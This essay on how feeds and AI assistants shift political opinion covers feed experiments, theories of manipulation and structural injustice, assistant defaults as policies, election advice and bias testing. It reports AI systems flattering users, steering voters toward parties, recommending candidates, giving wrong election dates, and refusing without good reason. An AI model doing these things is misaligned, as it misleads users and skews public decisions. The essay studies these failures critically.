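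Suppose a news app has equal numbers of articles for and against the customs union. The articles against have angrier headlines, so readers click on 6% of those they see, compared with 5% of the articles in favour. The app begins with an even mix and resets it each week in proportion to the clicks each side got the week before. After *t* weeks,

*share of articles against joining = 1.2ᵗ / (1.2ᵗ + 1)*

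This comes to 55% after one week, 67% after four and 86% after ten. Suppose that a completely one-sided feed would turn 2% of its readers against joining, and that a partial imbalance has a proportionate effect. If the app has 2.5 million readers, the mix after ten weeks would turn about 36,000 of them against joining, even though nobody who works on the app has a view about customs unions. If the articles in favour had been given the livelier headlines, the app would have drifted the other way.

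Real feeds are messier because people adapt to them. Readers follow accounts that the feed has shown them, and writers produce more of whatever gets attention. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* uses Facebook's many changes of metric to illustrate how little control engineers have over the outcome.

Clicks are a poor guide to what people want to read about politics, which weakens a platform's claim that it only gives people what they want. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24). Users liked the algorithm's picks slightly more overall, but they liked its *political* picks less than the recent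 political tweets.

Ranking posts by what people say they want has side effects too. When Milli and colleagues reranked the same tweets by whether users said they wanted more like them, the selection became less angry and less partisan. This was almost entirely because tweets from the other political side disappeared, along with attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

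An assistant trained for approval could drift in a similar way. Suppose the company tests two answers about the customs union, each leaning slightly towards a different side, and 60% of raters already favour joining. If all raters prefer the answer that leans their way, the one favouring joining wins by 60 to 40. The company then gives that answer to all users, including the undecided. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. OpenAI had not intended the flattery, which was general rather than political.

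### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

The largest experiments on feeds were run around the 2020 US presidential election, in the same collaboration with Meta that hid political adverts. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part between October and December, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. In another experiment, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds reduced people's knowledge of the news but did not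 make them less polarised.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down some users' feeds. Over three months, such posts made up 36.2% of what those users saw, compared with 53.7% for the rest of the 23,377 participants. The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

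Two later experiments on X did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes one that changed people's feeds without the company's help. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 Americans installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. For a week, the extension moved these posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's feeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than a comparison group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals narrowly exclude zero. The researchers say these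 changes are as large as three years or more of the national trend in hostility between parties, but they measured the changes a day after the experiment ended, so they may not have lasted.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied X's own algorithm without altering it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

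People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions than people who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

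### Why the results differ

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people followed while it was on. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. People who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists. People still see posts from the accounts they follow after returning to a chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off does not undo its influence. Most people in the 2020 experiments had used Facebook's or Instagram's algorithm for years, so the researchers could only test switching it off.

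Another possible explanation is that people with a chronological feed react differently to new content. The algorithmic feed was the default on X, so they had gone out of their way to choose the chronological one. The contrast remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality.

The experiments also measured different things. The Meta studies looked mainly at polarisation and other attitudes that rarely change within three months, especially during a presidential election. X's algorithm didn't change party loyalty or hostility either, but it did change opinions about current events, which are probably easier to shift.

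Piccardi and colleagues did change hostility between the parties, perhaps because they targeted the posts most likely to cause it. Their extension cut exposure to these posts by 91%, and about a third of the posts their participants normally saw were political. On Facebook, only about 7% of what the median user saw was political, and Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded friends, which must have included many posts unrelated to politics.

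Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that a chronological feed is not a reasonable baseline for strong claims about Facebook's algorithm without details of which posts were eligible to appear in it. A chronological feed of only friends' original posts, for example, would probably have performed very differently. If the algorithm and the chronological feed polarise people equally, an experiment that compares them will find no difference in polarisation.

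Even an effect too small for these experiments to detect could matter over time. According to the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, the 2020 experiments suggest that changing Facebook's algorithm for six weeks alters hostility between parties by less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a nationwide rise of 1.1. If an effect of 0.03 recurred every six weeks and never faded, it would reach 1.1 in under five years. The effect very probably does fade, and the Integrity Institute sees other reasons to doubt that social media has contributed much to polarisation. None of these experiments could measure how algorithms change what people write, because the treated and untreated users read the same writers.

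The X experiment is the best evidence so far that a commercial feed has moved political opinion in one direction, but it does not show whether anyone chose that direction. Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months when the experiment ran in 2023, and he endorsed Trump a year later. But an earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners. Ranking by engagement may therefore be enough to produce a rightward lean, even if it was not the only cause in 2023.

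### Manipulation without a manipulator

Most philosophers who write about manipulation think it requires an intention to get someone to do something, according to Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). The post describes an imaginary Instagram engineer whose algorithm is supposed to find videos and adverts that interest people. Instead, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views videos that call for insurrection, alongside adverts for guns, because some viewers find the videos thrilling and others watch in horror. The engineer had no idea this would happen, so if manipulation requires intention, nobody has manipulated these viewers.

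Dropping the requirement would make too many things manipulative. In another of the post's examples, Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed Daniel's reasoning but has not manipulated him. The post therefore adds a condition that the influence must be there partly *because* it tends to bypass people's reasoning. The videos meet this condition because they are in the feed for their effect on viewers, whereas the stranger's looks have nothing to do with their effect on Daniel. By this test, a bee orchid manipulates bees, since its flowers look like female bees only because this attracts males. People will disagree about whether that result is absurd or exactly right.

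Michael Klenk thinks manipulation requires only carelessness. In his view, a manipulator chooses a method because it works and not because it reveals reasons to the other person. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk compares this to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who does not care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who means to deceive. This describes the news app's managers fairly well if they never asked *why* angry headlines get more clicks. Its implications for the app itself are less clear, because software cannot care about anyone's reasons. Klenk once thought this made software manipulative, but he is no longer sure that the concept applies to it.

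He avoids the problem by asking what it takes to *be* manipulated. Othello would have been just as badly misled if Iago had been a robot without intentions. He argues that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. The words "in the relevant way" exclude cases like a hostage who takes up the piano because there is nothing else in the cellar. The kidnapping led to her love of music, but she could have come to love it in similar circumstances without any injustice. On this account, if people have a right to the truth and a recommender system makes them believe falsehoods, they are manipulated even if there is no manipulator.

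This account seems too broad. Klenk accepts that a city manipulates people if its underpasses are too low for them to reach a public beach, but the underpasses block people without affecting how they think. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint also acts because of an injustice, but most people would call that coercion rather than manipulation. The account also doesn't help much in deciding whether drift wrongs a public, because we have to identify an injustice before we can say that anyone was manipulated.

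Other critics of online influence think talk of manipulation is a distraction. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, argues that it exaggerates how much control platforms have, since most online adverts hardly work. In one study from 2009, about 8% of users accounted for 85% of clicks on adverts. White builds instead on C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value capture*, in which people replace their rich values with a simple measure that somebody else supplies, as when a politician who wanted to inform voters starts writing for likes. Value capture may well be a separate harm. But the worry about drift holds even if most adverts are weak, because drift needs only a small average effect in one direction.

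The label matters little to the news app's readers, who have changed their minds for the same bad reasons whatever anyone intended, but it matters more for what a critic has to prove. To prove intention, she would need something like an email in which a manager asks for the lean. To prove carelessness, she would need records of how the company chose and tested its objective. To pass the Cardiff test, she would have to show that the angry articles fill the app because of how they affect readers, which an engineer could probably find out from the code. Carelessness seems the better standard for blaming a company, and the Cardiff test seems better for deciding whether its software manipulates people.

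### Injustice without a culprit

If nobody was even careless, the complaint has to be structural. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the best-known account of such cases in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy spends her savings on a car so she can live further from work, then finds a flat she can afford, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance. She and her children may soon be homeless, though everyone she has dealt with has followed the law and some have been kind.

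Young calls this *structural injustice*. It exists when social processes put large groups of people at risk of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving others more power or opportunity. The processes consist mostly of ordinary people pursuing their own aims within accepted rules.

We usually assign responsibility by blaming whoever caused a harm, which tends to excuse everyone else. Young calls this the liability model. In her alternative, the *social connection model*, everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. They need not feel guilty, because the responsibility concerns what they do next, and they can fulfil it only by acting together. How much each should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and how easily they can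 organise. Victims share the responsibility too, since they often have the strongest interest in change.

Young was not writing about feeds or chatbots, but her model is easy to apply to them.

| Who contributes | How they contribute | Power to change things | What they might owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Chooses the objective | Most | Test for political effects, publish the results and try other objectives |
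| Advertisers | Pay for people's attention | Considerable, if they act together | Press for those tests |
| Politicians and activists | Write whatever spreads | Some | Agree limits with their rivals |
| Users | Click on posts and rate answers | Very little alone | Support outside checks and share data with researchers |

Users can organise more easily than one might expect. Piccardi's browser extension reordered X feeds without X's cooperation. Stanford University (2025) suggests that similar tools may one day let people control their own algorithms. A farmers' association could ask its members to install such an extension, or to record what an AI assistant tells them about the customs union.

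A drifting feed is less obviously unjust in Young's sense. A change in public opinion is not domination, and opinion has always drifted with fashions that nobody chose. The case for calling the drift unjust is stronger if it keeps harming the same people. If calm corrections always get fewer clicks than angry claims, people who are regularly the subject of angry claims can never reply effectively and lose some of their ability to take part in politics.

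### Companies that know

Many critics will find this account too lenient. A factory owner who learns that his waste is poisoning a river and carries on is an ordinary wrongdoer. We wouldn't say that he merely shares responsibility with his customers. Similarly, if a platform knows that its feed is shifting opinion and leaves the feed unchanged because engagement is high, calling the harm "structural" may only excuse the platform.

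Young did not mean to excuse such people. She kept the liability model for those who knowingly do wrong, and thought that the owners and managers of sweatshops deserved blame even though shoppers and clothing brands shared responsibility for the system. Martha Nussbaum goes further in her foreword to the book, arguing that if someone has a responsibility to act and does nothing, we can in time blame them for it. Maeve McKeown distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice: those that nobody can change, those that powerful agents could change but don't, and those that powerful agents deliberately keep going because they benefit.

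What a company is guilty of can therefore depend on how much it knows. Twitter's own researchers reported in 2021 that its algorithm amplified the political right more than the left in six of the seven countries they studied, and said they did not know why. Since then, the company has not been able to claim that it was unaware of the imbalance, and since Gauthier and colleagues published their results, it has also had evidence of an effect on opinion. OpenAI did better by withdrawing its flattering update within days, but it had released the update because users in its trials seemed to like it, even though some of its testers felt that something was off.

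A company has less of an excuse if the remedy is cheap. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down the feed on X, they found no significant change in time spent there or in how often people liked or reposted what they saw. Their experiment was too small to rule out modest drops in use, which could lose a platform a lot of money. If one platform accepts such losses, users and advertisers may move to a rival that does not. Blaming one company is then justified but insufficient, and Young's point about acting together also applies to competitors.

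Running a feed that one knows will influence opinion also can't be wrong in itself, because every order of posts influences opinion somehow. In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, even a random recommender changed people's tastes. A company is an ordinary wrongdoer only if it knows, or has been careless about finding out, that its system pushes people in a particular direction by something other than reasons, and it has a better option. The news app's managers could discover the imbalance after ten weeks by counting the articles, and they could correct it the same afternoon.

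## Judging an AI assistant's default behaviour as a policy

An AI company has a harder job than the managers of the news app, who could fix their feed once they had counted the articles. The company has to decide in advance how its assistant will answer questions that nobody there will ever see. An assistant's *default behaviour* is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything different. One argument, which some AI companies now partly accept, is that a company should judge a default as a policy, by its effects on everyone who asks.

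### One choice, millions of conversations

If Ben's uncle tells him to vote for the farmers' party, the uncle only needs to consider whether this is good advice for Ben. A company whose assistant gives the same advice also needs to consider what happens when a million people get it, since the effects of advice that pushes them all the same way do not cancel out.

For several hours in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing the instructions. One edit had altered a huge number of conversations at once. Users noticed because the topic was so out of place, but they would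 probably have missed an edit that only changed which arguments came first when somebody asked about South Africa.

Anthropic's constitution for its assistant Claude, published in January 2026, recommends that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask "what response policy would be best overall", since it usually can't verify who is writing. The constitution also warns that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It asks Claude to encourage independent thinking rather than reliance on Claude.

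### "Who should I vote for?"

Suppose candidates A and B are running for president of the customs-union country, which has 10 million voters. In the last week, a million people ask the assistant "Who should I vote for?" Half of them already favour a candidate and want a second opinion. Another quarter are curious, are testing the assistant for bias, or can't vote. The remaining 250,000 are undecided. Of these, 150,000 are willing to read a long answer, and 100,000 are in a hurry and will vote for whomever the assistant names. The assistant can't tell these people apart, because they all asked the question in the same words.

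The assistant could recommend a candidate. Suppose candidate A would better serve the priorities of half of the 100,000 hurried voters, and candidate B those of the other half. Without help, 30% of each half would choose the wrong candidate, so the mistakes would cancel out. The assistant names the right candidate 85% of the time, but all of its mistakes favour A. If every hurried voter follows its recommendation, the number of mistaken votes falls from 30,000 to 15,000, so each voter was sensible to ask. But A now gets 65,000 of their votes and B gets 35,000, which moves the gap between the candidates by 30,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points in an election with 10 million votes. A reply can therefore help the average person who receives it and still be a bad policy. If the assistant's mistakes had been evenly split, the same accuracy would have left the gap unchanged.

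Real chatbots seem to make one-sided mistakes. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the profiles of voters for many parties. In 56% of cases, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first. *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* also reports that ChatGPT and Gemini tend to favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for.

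The assistant could refuse to answer. The hurried voters would remain badly informed, and some might not vote. If 10,000 of those who stayed at home would have favoured B by 60% to 40%, their absence would shift the margin by 2,000 votes towards A.

The assistant could describe both candidates. Suppose 2% of the 250,000 undecided voters choose whichever candidate comes first, when they would otherwise have chosen the other. If A always comes first, the gap between the candidates moves by 10,000 votes. If the order is random for each voter, it typically moves by only about 140. Random order would not help, though, if the assistant always described A more vividly.

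The assistant could instead **ask about the user's values** and compare the candidates' positions with the answers. Suppose the 150,000 patient voters answer its questions, which are mostly about food prices and hardly at all about farms. If this moves a net 2% of them from B to A, the gap between the candidates shifts by 6,000 votes in A's favour.

| Response | Shift in the gap | Who gets a poor answer |
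|---|---|---|
| Recommend a candidate | 30,000 votes | The 15,000 people it points to the wrong one |
| Refuse | 2,000 | Everyone who wanted help |
| Describe both, A first | 10,000 | People who wanted a short answer |
| Describe both, random order | About 140 | People who wanted a short answer |
| Ask about values | 6,000 | People who give up, or whose concerns it never asks about |

These numbers are invented, and other assumptions would change the ranking. Whether users learn anything also matters. Refusing shifts the gap less than asking users about their values does, but it teaches them nothing. A reasonable default might combine the last two responses by asking what the user cares about, comparing the candidates in random order, and showing how each comparison follows from what the user said.

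Some evidence suggests that such conversations inform people. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which Semra Sevi and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 young Canadians without a party to use a voting-advice chatbot that adapted to their policy priorities. The researchers found large gains in knowledge. But a chatbot can teach its users a lot and still favour one side politically, so its designers would have to check separately how well it informs people and whether it is biased.

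### Voting advice in the 2026 midterms

American voters put similar questions to real assistants in 2026. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026). ChatGPT had earlier refused to discuss politics with him. This time it said it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. When he asked about immigration, it said that one Senate candidate had published little on the subject, and that it had avoided assuming she held the usual Democratic positions.

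This is close to the default suggested above, but it has a weakness. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a voter's existing views, leaving the voter more confident without having learned much. Johnson himself called ChatGPT "a people pleaser".

Claude recommended a specific candidate to other voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Taylor, a liberal Democrat, asked Claude for strategic options in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. She wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican, from taking one of the two places in the general election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman, a city council member.

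Whether this was good advice depends partly on how many other people got it. Suppose Bass was on 35%, Raman on 28% and Pratt on 27%. One voter who switched from Raman to Bass would change nothing, but if a tenth of Raman's supporters did so, she would fall to about 25% and Pratt would take the second place. The advice would then have helped the candidate it was supposed to stop. (Those percentages are invented. In the real primary Pratt lost, and both Bass and Raman advanced.)

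It isn't clear how common such recommendations were. The Princeton group's study of ChatGPT found hardly any, but *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported the day before the election that chatbots were recommending candidates. Persistence may explain the difference, since Taylor got her recommendation only after sharpening her question.

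Assistants can also affect an election by getting practical details wrong. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, assessed 2,400 prompts and responses from six chatbots in their default form. *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 29% of answers to ordinary questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Only 6% were inaccurate, but these included two in which Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for election day. In Spanish, 55% of answers contained inaccurate or incomplete information. GPT-5.5's share of complete and accurate answers fell from 89% in English to 82% in Spanish, while Muse Spark's fell from 61% to under 40%. States United found that the platforms it tested directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

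A user who gets one incomplete answer about postal ballots can fix the problem with a phone call. But if an assistant gives Spanish speakers incomplete answers by default, it makes voting harder for them than for English speakers. If the two groups vote differently, this could reduce one side's votes, even though the answers contain no political opinions.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026, just before the midterms. This version is organised around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*,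 Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one.

On politics, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) promises to keep ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". It says the model should not conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge a user one way. The customs-union assistant conceals nothing, but its lean would probably still break the same passage's rule against manipulating users.

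OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why an assistant can pick up a user's preferred tone from hints but should drop its objectivity only when someone explicitly tells it to. This is a sensible precaution against an assistant slowly adopting the politics of whoever is talking to it. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose.

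Anthropic's rules are similar. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise. Businesses that build products on Claude don't have to follow these standards, as long as they keep to Anthropic's usage policy. A voter who uses such a product may not know who set its default behaviour.

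### Testing for even-handedness

Both companies test whether their models follow these rules. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One pair, for example, asked a model to defend Democratic health policies and then Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six, graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally thorough and helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, scored 95% and 96%.

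OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five political angles, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A model graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
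- refusing to answer without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was rare when questions were neutral or slightly slanted. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias, especially those from the left.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, and if one in 200 did concern politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, so the estimate would allow up to 250,000 slanted responses a day. Whether these responses matter depends on whether they lean the same way, which the estimate doesn't show.

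The customs-union assistant might do well on Anthropic's test because it could write equally good essays for and against joining, and show its lean only when somebody asked a neutral question. Paired requests show whether a model serves both sides' supporters equally, but many of the people it could sway support neither. OpenAI's test does include neutral questions, but its average over 100 topics could hide a lean on one of them. Anthropic's test also evaluates only one reply at a time, whereas Johnson's conversation lasted hours.

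Another problem with using models as graders is that they could agree with each other and still be wrong in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness about 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one of them, while polite and neutral, didn't do what the user had asked.

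Independent researchers have tested the models too. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against their developers' own rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time on average and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time, but GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, including the one about avoiding political manipulation. A study of 16 million chatbot responses about the 2024 US election, led by Sarah Cen, found that the traits models associated with each candidate shifted over the course of the campaign (Fortune, 2025). A company that tests a model only once, before launch, would not notice such a change.

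### Influence that nobody asked for

None of these tests measures whether people change their minds. Experiments show that chatbots can change people's minds when told to persuade them, but a default matters most when the user wanted something else, such as help with writing.

In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set it up to favour one side. Those who used it were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had shifted towards it too.

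The GPT-3 result has held up, though the model itself is long obsolete. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two experiments with about 2,600 people and more political topics, such as the death penalty. Biased suggestions again shifted opinions, and most people didn't notice the bias. Warning them about it, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect, so companies may not be able to make a slanted default acceptable by disclosing it.

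Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) had about 300 Democrats and Republicans discuss unfamiliar policies with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, or consult it while dividing a city's budget between services such as education and public safety. Participants tended to move towards the chatbot's politics, even when these conflicted with their own party's. The researchers had told the biased chatbots to answer as strong partisans, so they leaned much more heavily than commercial assistants usually do. Hewitt and colleagues found that ordinary models without such instructions also shift opinions.

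Flattery is a different kind of default because it has no political direction of its own. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering answers as better. The study cited by Enríquez and colleagues found that political flattery also makes people more certain. An assistant that flattered both sides might leave the result of a vote unchanged while making losers less willing to accept it. Measuring only the shift in the gap, as in the worked case, would miss this harm.

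### "No default is neutral"

Critics often object that judging defaults as policies assumes a neutral default exists. Every answer has to put something first, leave things out and choose between words such as "undocumented" and "illegal". Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and governments that demand neutral models face the same difficulty.

But some defaults are still less biased than others. In the worked case, putting A first moves the gap by 10,000 votes, while random order moves it by about 140. A company can choose random order without knowing what perfect neutrality is, just as a football referee can toss a coin for ends without proving that the pitch is level.

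The objection is harder to answer when people disagree about the facts. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study, chatbots refuted 91% of misleading English prompts, such as one based on the premise that noncitizens were voting undetected in Ohio. Someone who believes this will see the refutation as bias, but an assistant that gave the belief equal time would mislead everyone else. The company has to decide which disputes are open, and it can't defend that decision by claiming to be neutral.

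Refusing to answer shapes opinion too, and OpenAI's test rightly counts unjustified refusals as a form of bias. Refusals probably matter most to people who have nobody else to ask, or whose next source would be worse. A company therefore can't escape responsibility by keeping its assistant quiet. Refusing is also a policy, and the company has to compare its effects with those of the alternatives.

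### The person who asked

Policy thinking may also seem unfair to the person asking. A friend who knew that Taylor wanted to stop Pratt would have told her what he thought, whatever a million strangers might do with the same advice. Similarly, a sheep farmer who says she cares only about keeping her farm doesn't need a balanced essay on cheaper food.

A policy doesn't have to treat everyone alike, though. A rule such as "If the user's own priorities clearly favour one option, say so and explain why" would let the assistant give the farmer a direct answer. It would be risky only if the assistant tended to misread people's priorities in the same direction, and testers could check for that with invented users. In Taylor's case, the assistant could have explained that voting for Bass might backfire if many of Raman's supporters did the same, which would also have been better advice for her.

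Sometimes, however, the interests of the individual and the public conflict. The hurried voters in the worked case were better off with the recommendation, although it distorted the result. The company could remove the distortion by making the assistant less accurate for A's natural supporters until the mistakes balanced, but that would use those voters as a means to a less distorted result, and few people would accept it. If the company can't make the assistant more accurate for everybody else, it will have to withhold a recommendation that would have helped most of the people who wanted one. The objection still holds in such cases, though those voters usually lose little because they can still get facts and comparisons.

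### Authority over public opinion

Even a company that acts well has to decide how a large part of the electorate will hear about politics. Judging defaults as policies may make this worse, because the company then has to estimate how each default would affect an election and choose one. Benn and Lazar's objection to such power applies even if the company uses it carefully. A company that wanted to tilt the vote could also use these estimates.

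OpenAI raises a similar concern in its account of the Model Spec. If it trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it says, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It therefore prefers defaults that users can change. But most people rarely change defaults, and users can't correct a bias they haven't noticed.

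Publishing the rules helps because outsiders can then point out when an assistant breaks them. The legal scholar Yuval Shany argues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic's transparency could have been more meaningful. He notes that the constitution contains little about how it is used in training and leaves out hard questions, such as what happens if Claude's loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to a trustworthy information environment.

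Companies can also consult the public. When OpenAI compared people's preferences between answers with rankings based on its Model Spec, the two matched about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around a few subjects, including political content. So the public agreed with the company less often on the subject where its authority over opinion is most controversial. OpenAI was free to decide what to do about the disagreements, because a consultation gives the public no power to overrule the company.

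Good defaults answer much of the adding-up claim and the collective-victim claim, because they reduce manipulation and its effect on the vote. But the unjust-arrangement claim still stands, because voters can't dismiss whoever sets the defaults. Competition might help if rival assistants made different mistakes, but the six assistants that Hewitt and colleagues compared had similar effects on opinion.

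## Foreign influence operations and a people's right to govern itself

Suppose a government wants a neighbouring country to join the customs union it belongs to. It creates 2,000 social media accounts in the names of invented sheep farmers, who tell people that the union pays generous subsidies and buys a lot of lamb. Everything they say about the union is true, and hardly anyone changes their mind about joining because of them. Many of the neighbouring country's citizens would still think the foreign government had wronged them if they found out about the operation. They would probably appeal to the right to self-determination.

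### The right of self-determination

Self-determination is a people's right to decide its own political arrangements and future. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, all peoples "freely determine their political status". Colonies invoked this right when they claimed independence, and lawyers have since discussed it mostly in connection with secession. Tsagourias (2019) argues in *Electoral Cyber Interference, Self-Determination and The Principle of Non-Intervention in Cyberspace* that the right doesn't lapse once a people has its own state. It then becomes what the jurist Antonio Cassese called a right to "authentic self-government".

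A foreign army that installs a new government plainly violates a people's right to govern itself. The farmers invented by a foreign government are a harder case because citizens still cast the votes, officials count them honestly and the winning side gets its way. If the foreign government has violated the right, it must have done so by interfering with how citizens made up their minds.

### Intervention and coercion

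International law also prohibits intervening in another state's affairs. The International Court of Justice applied this prohibition in 1986, when it ruled against the United States for mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting rebels there. The court defined unlawful intervention as the use of coercion on a matter that a state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system. In 2007 someone flooded Estonian websites with traffic after the government decided to move a Soviet-era statue. Tsagourias thinks this was unlawful intervention if Russia did it to make Estonia reverse that decision.

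The invented farmers interfere with a free decision but don't threaten anyone. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of experts' view of how existing law applies to cyber operations, describes a coercive act as one that could compel a state to do something it otherwise wouldn't. The experts thought altering electronic ballots would break the rule, but that sending propaganda into another country generally doesn't violate its sovereignty.

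The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin had the same difficulty with Russia's operations in the 2016 US election, which included releasing hacked Democratic emails and running fake social media accounts. In *Did Russian Cyber-Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*, Ohlin (2017) could not clearly identify whom Russia had coerced, or what it had threatened to do if Americans elected Hillary Clinton. He later called such campaigns "corrosive, not coercive" in *A Roadmap for Fighting Election Interference*. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, states have not agreed that interference is illegal when it neither changes the vote count nor prevents an orderly election. Wheatley (2021), in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-Intervention Principle*, describes a "legal grey zone" in which foreign powers seem able to act with impunity.

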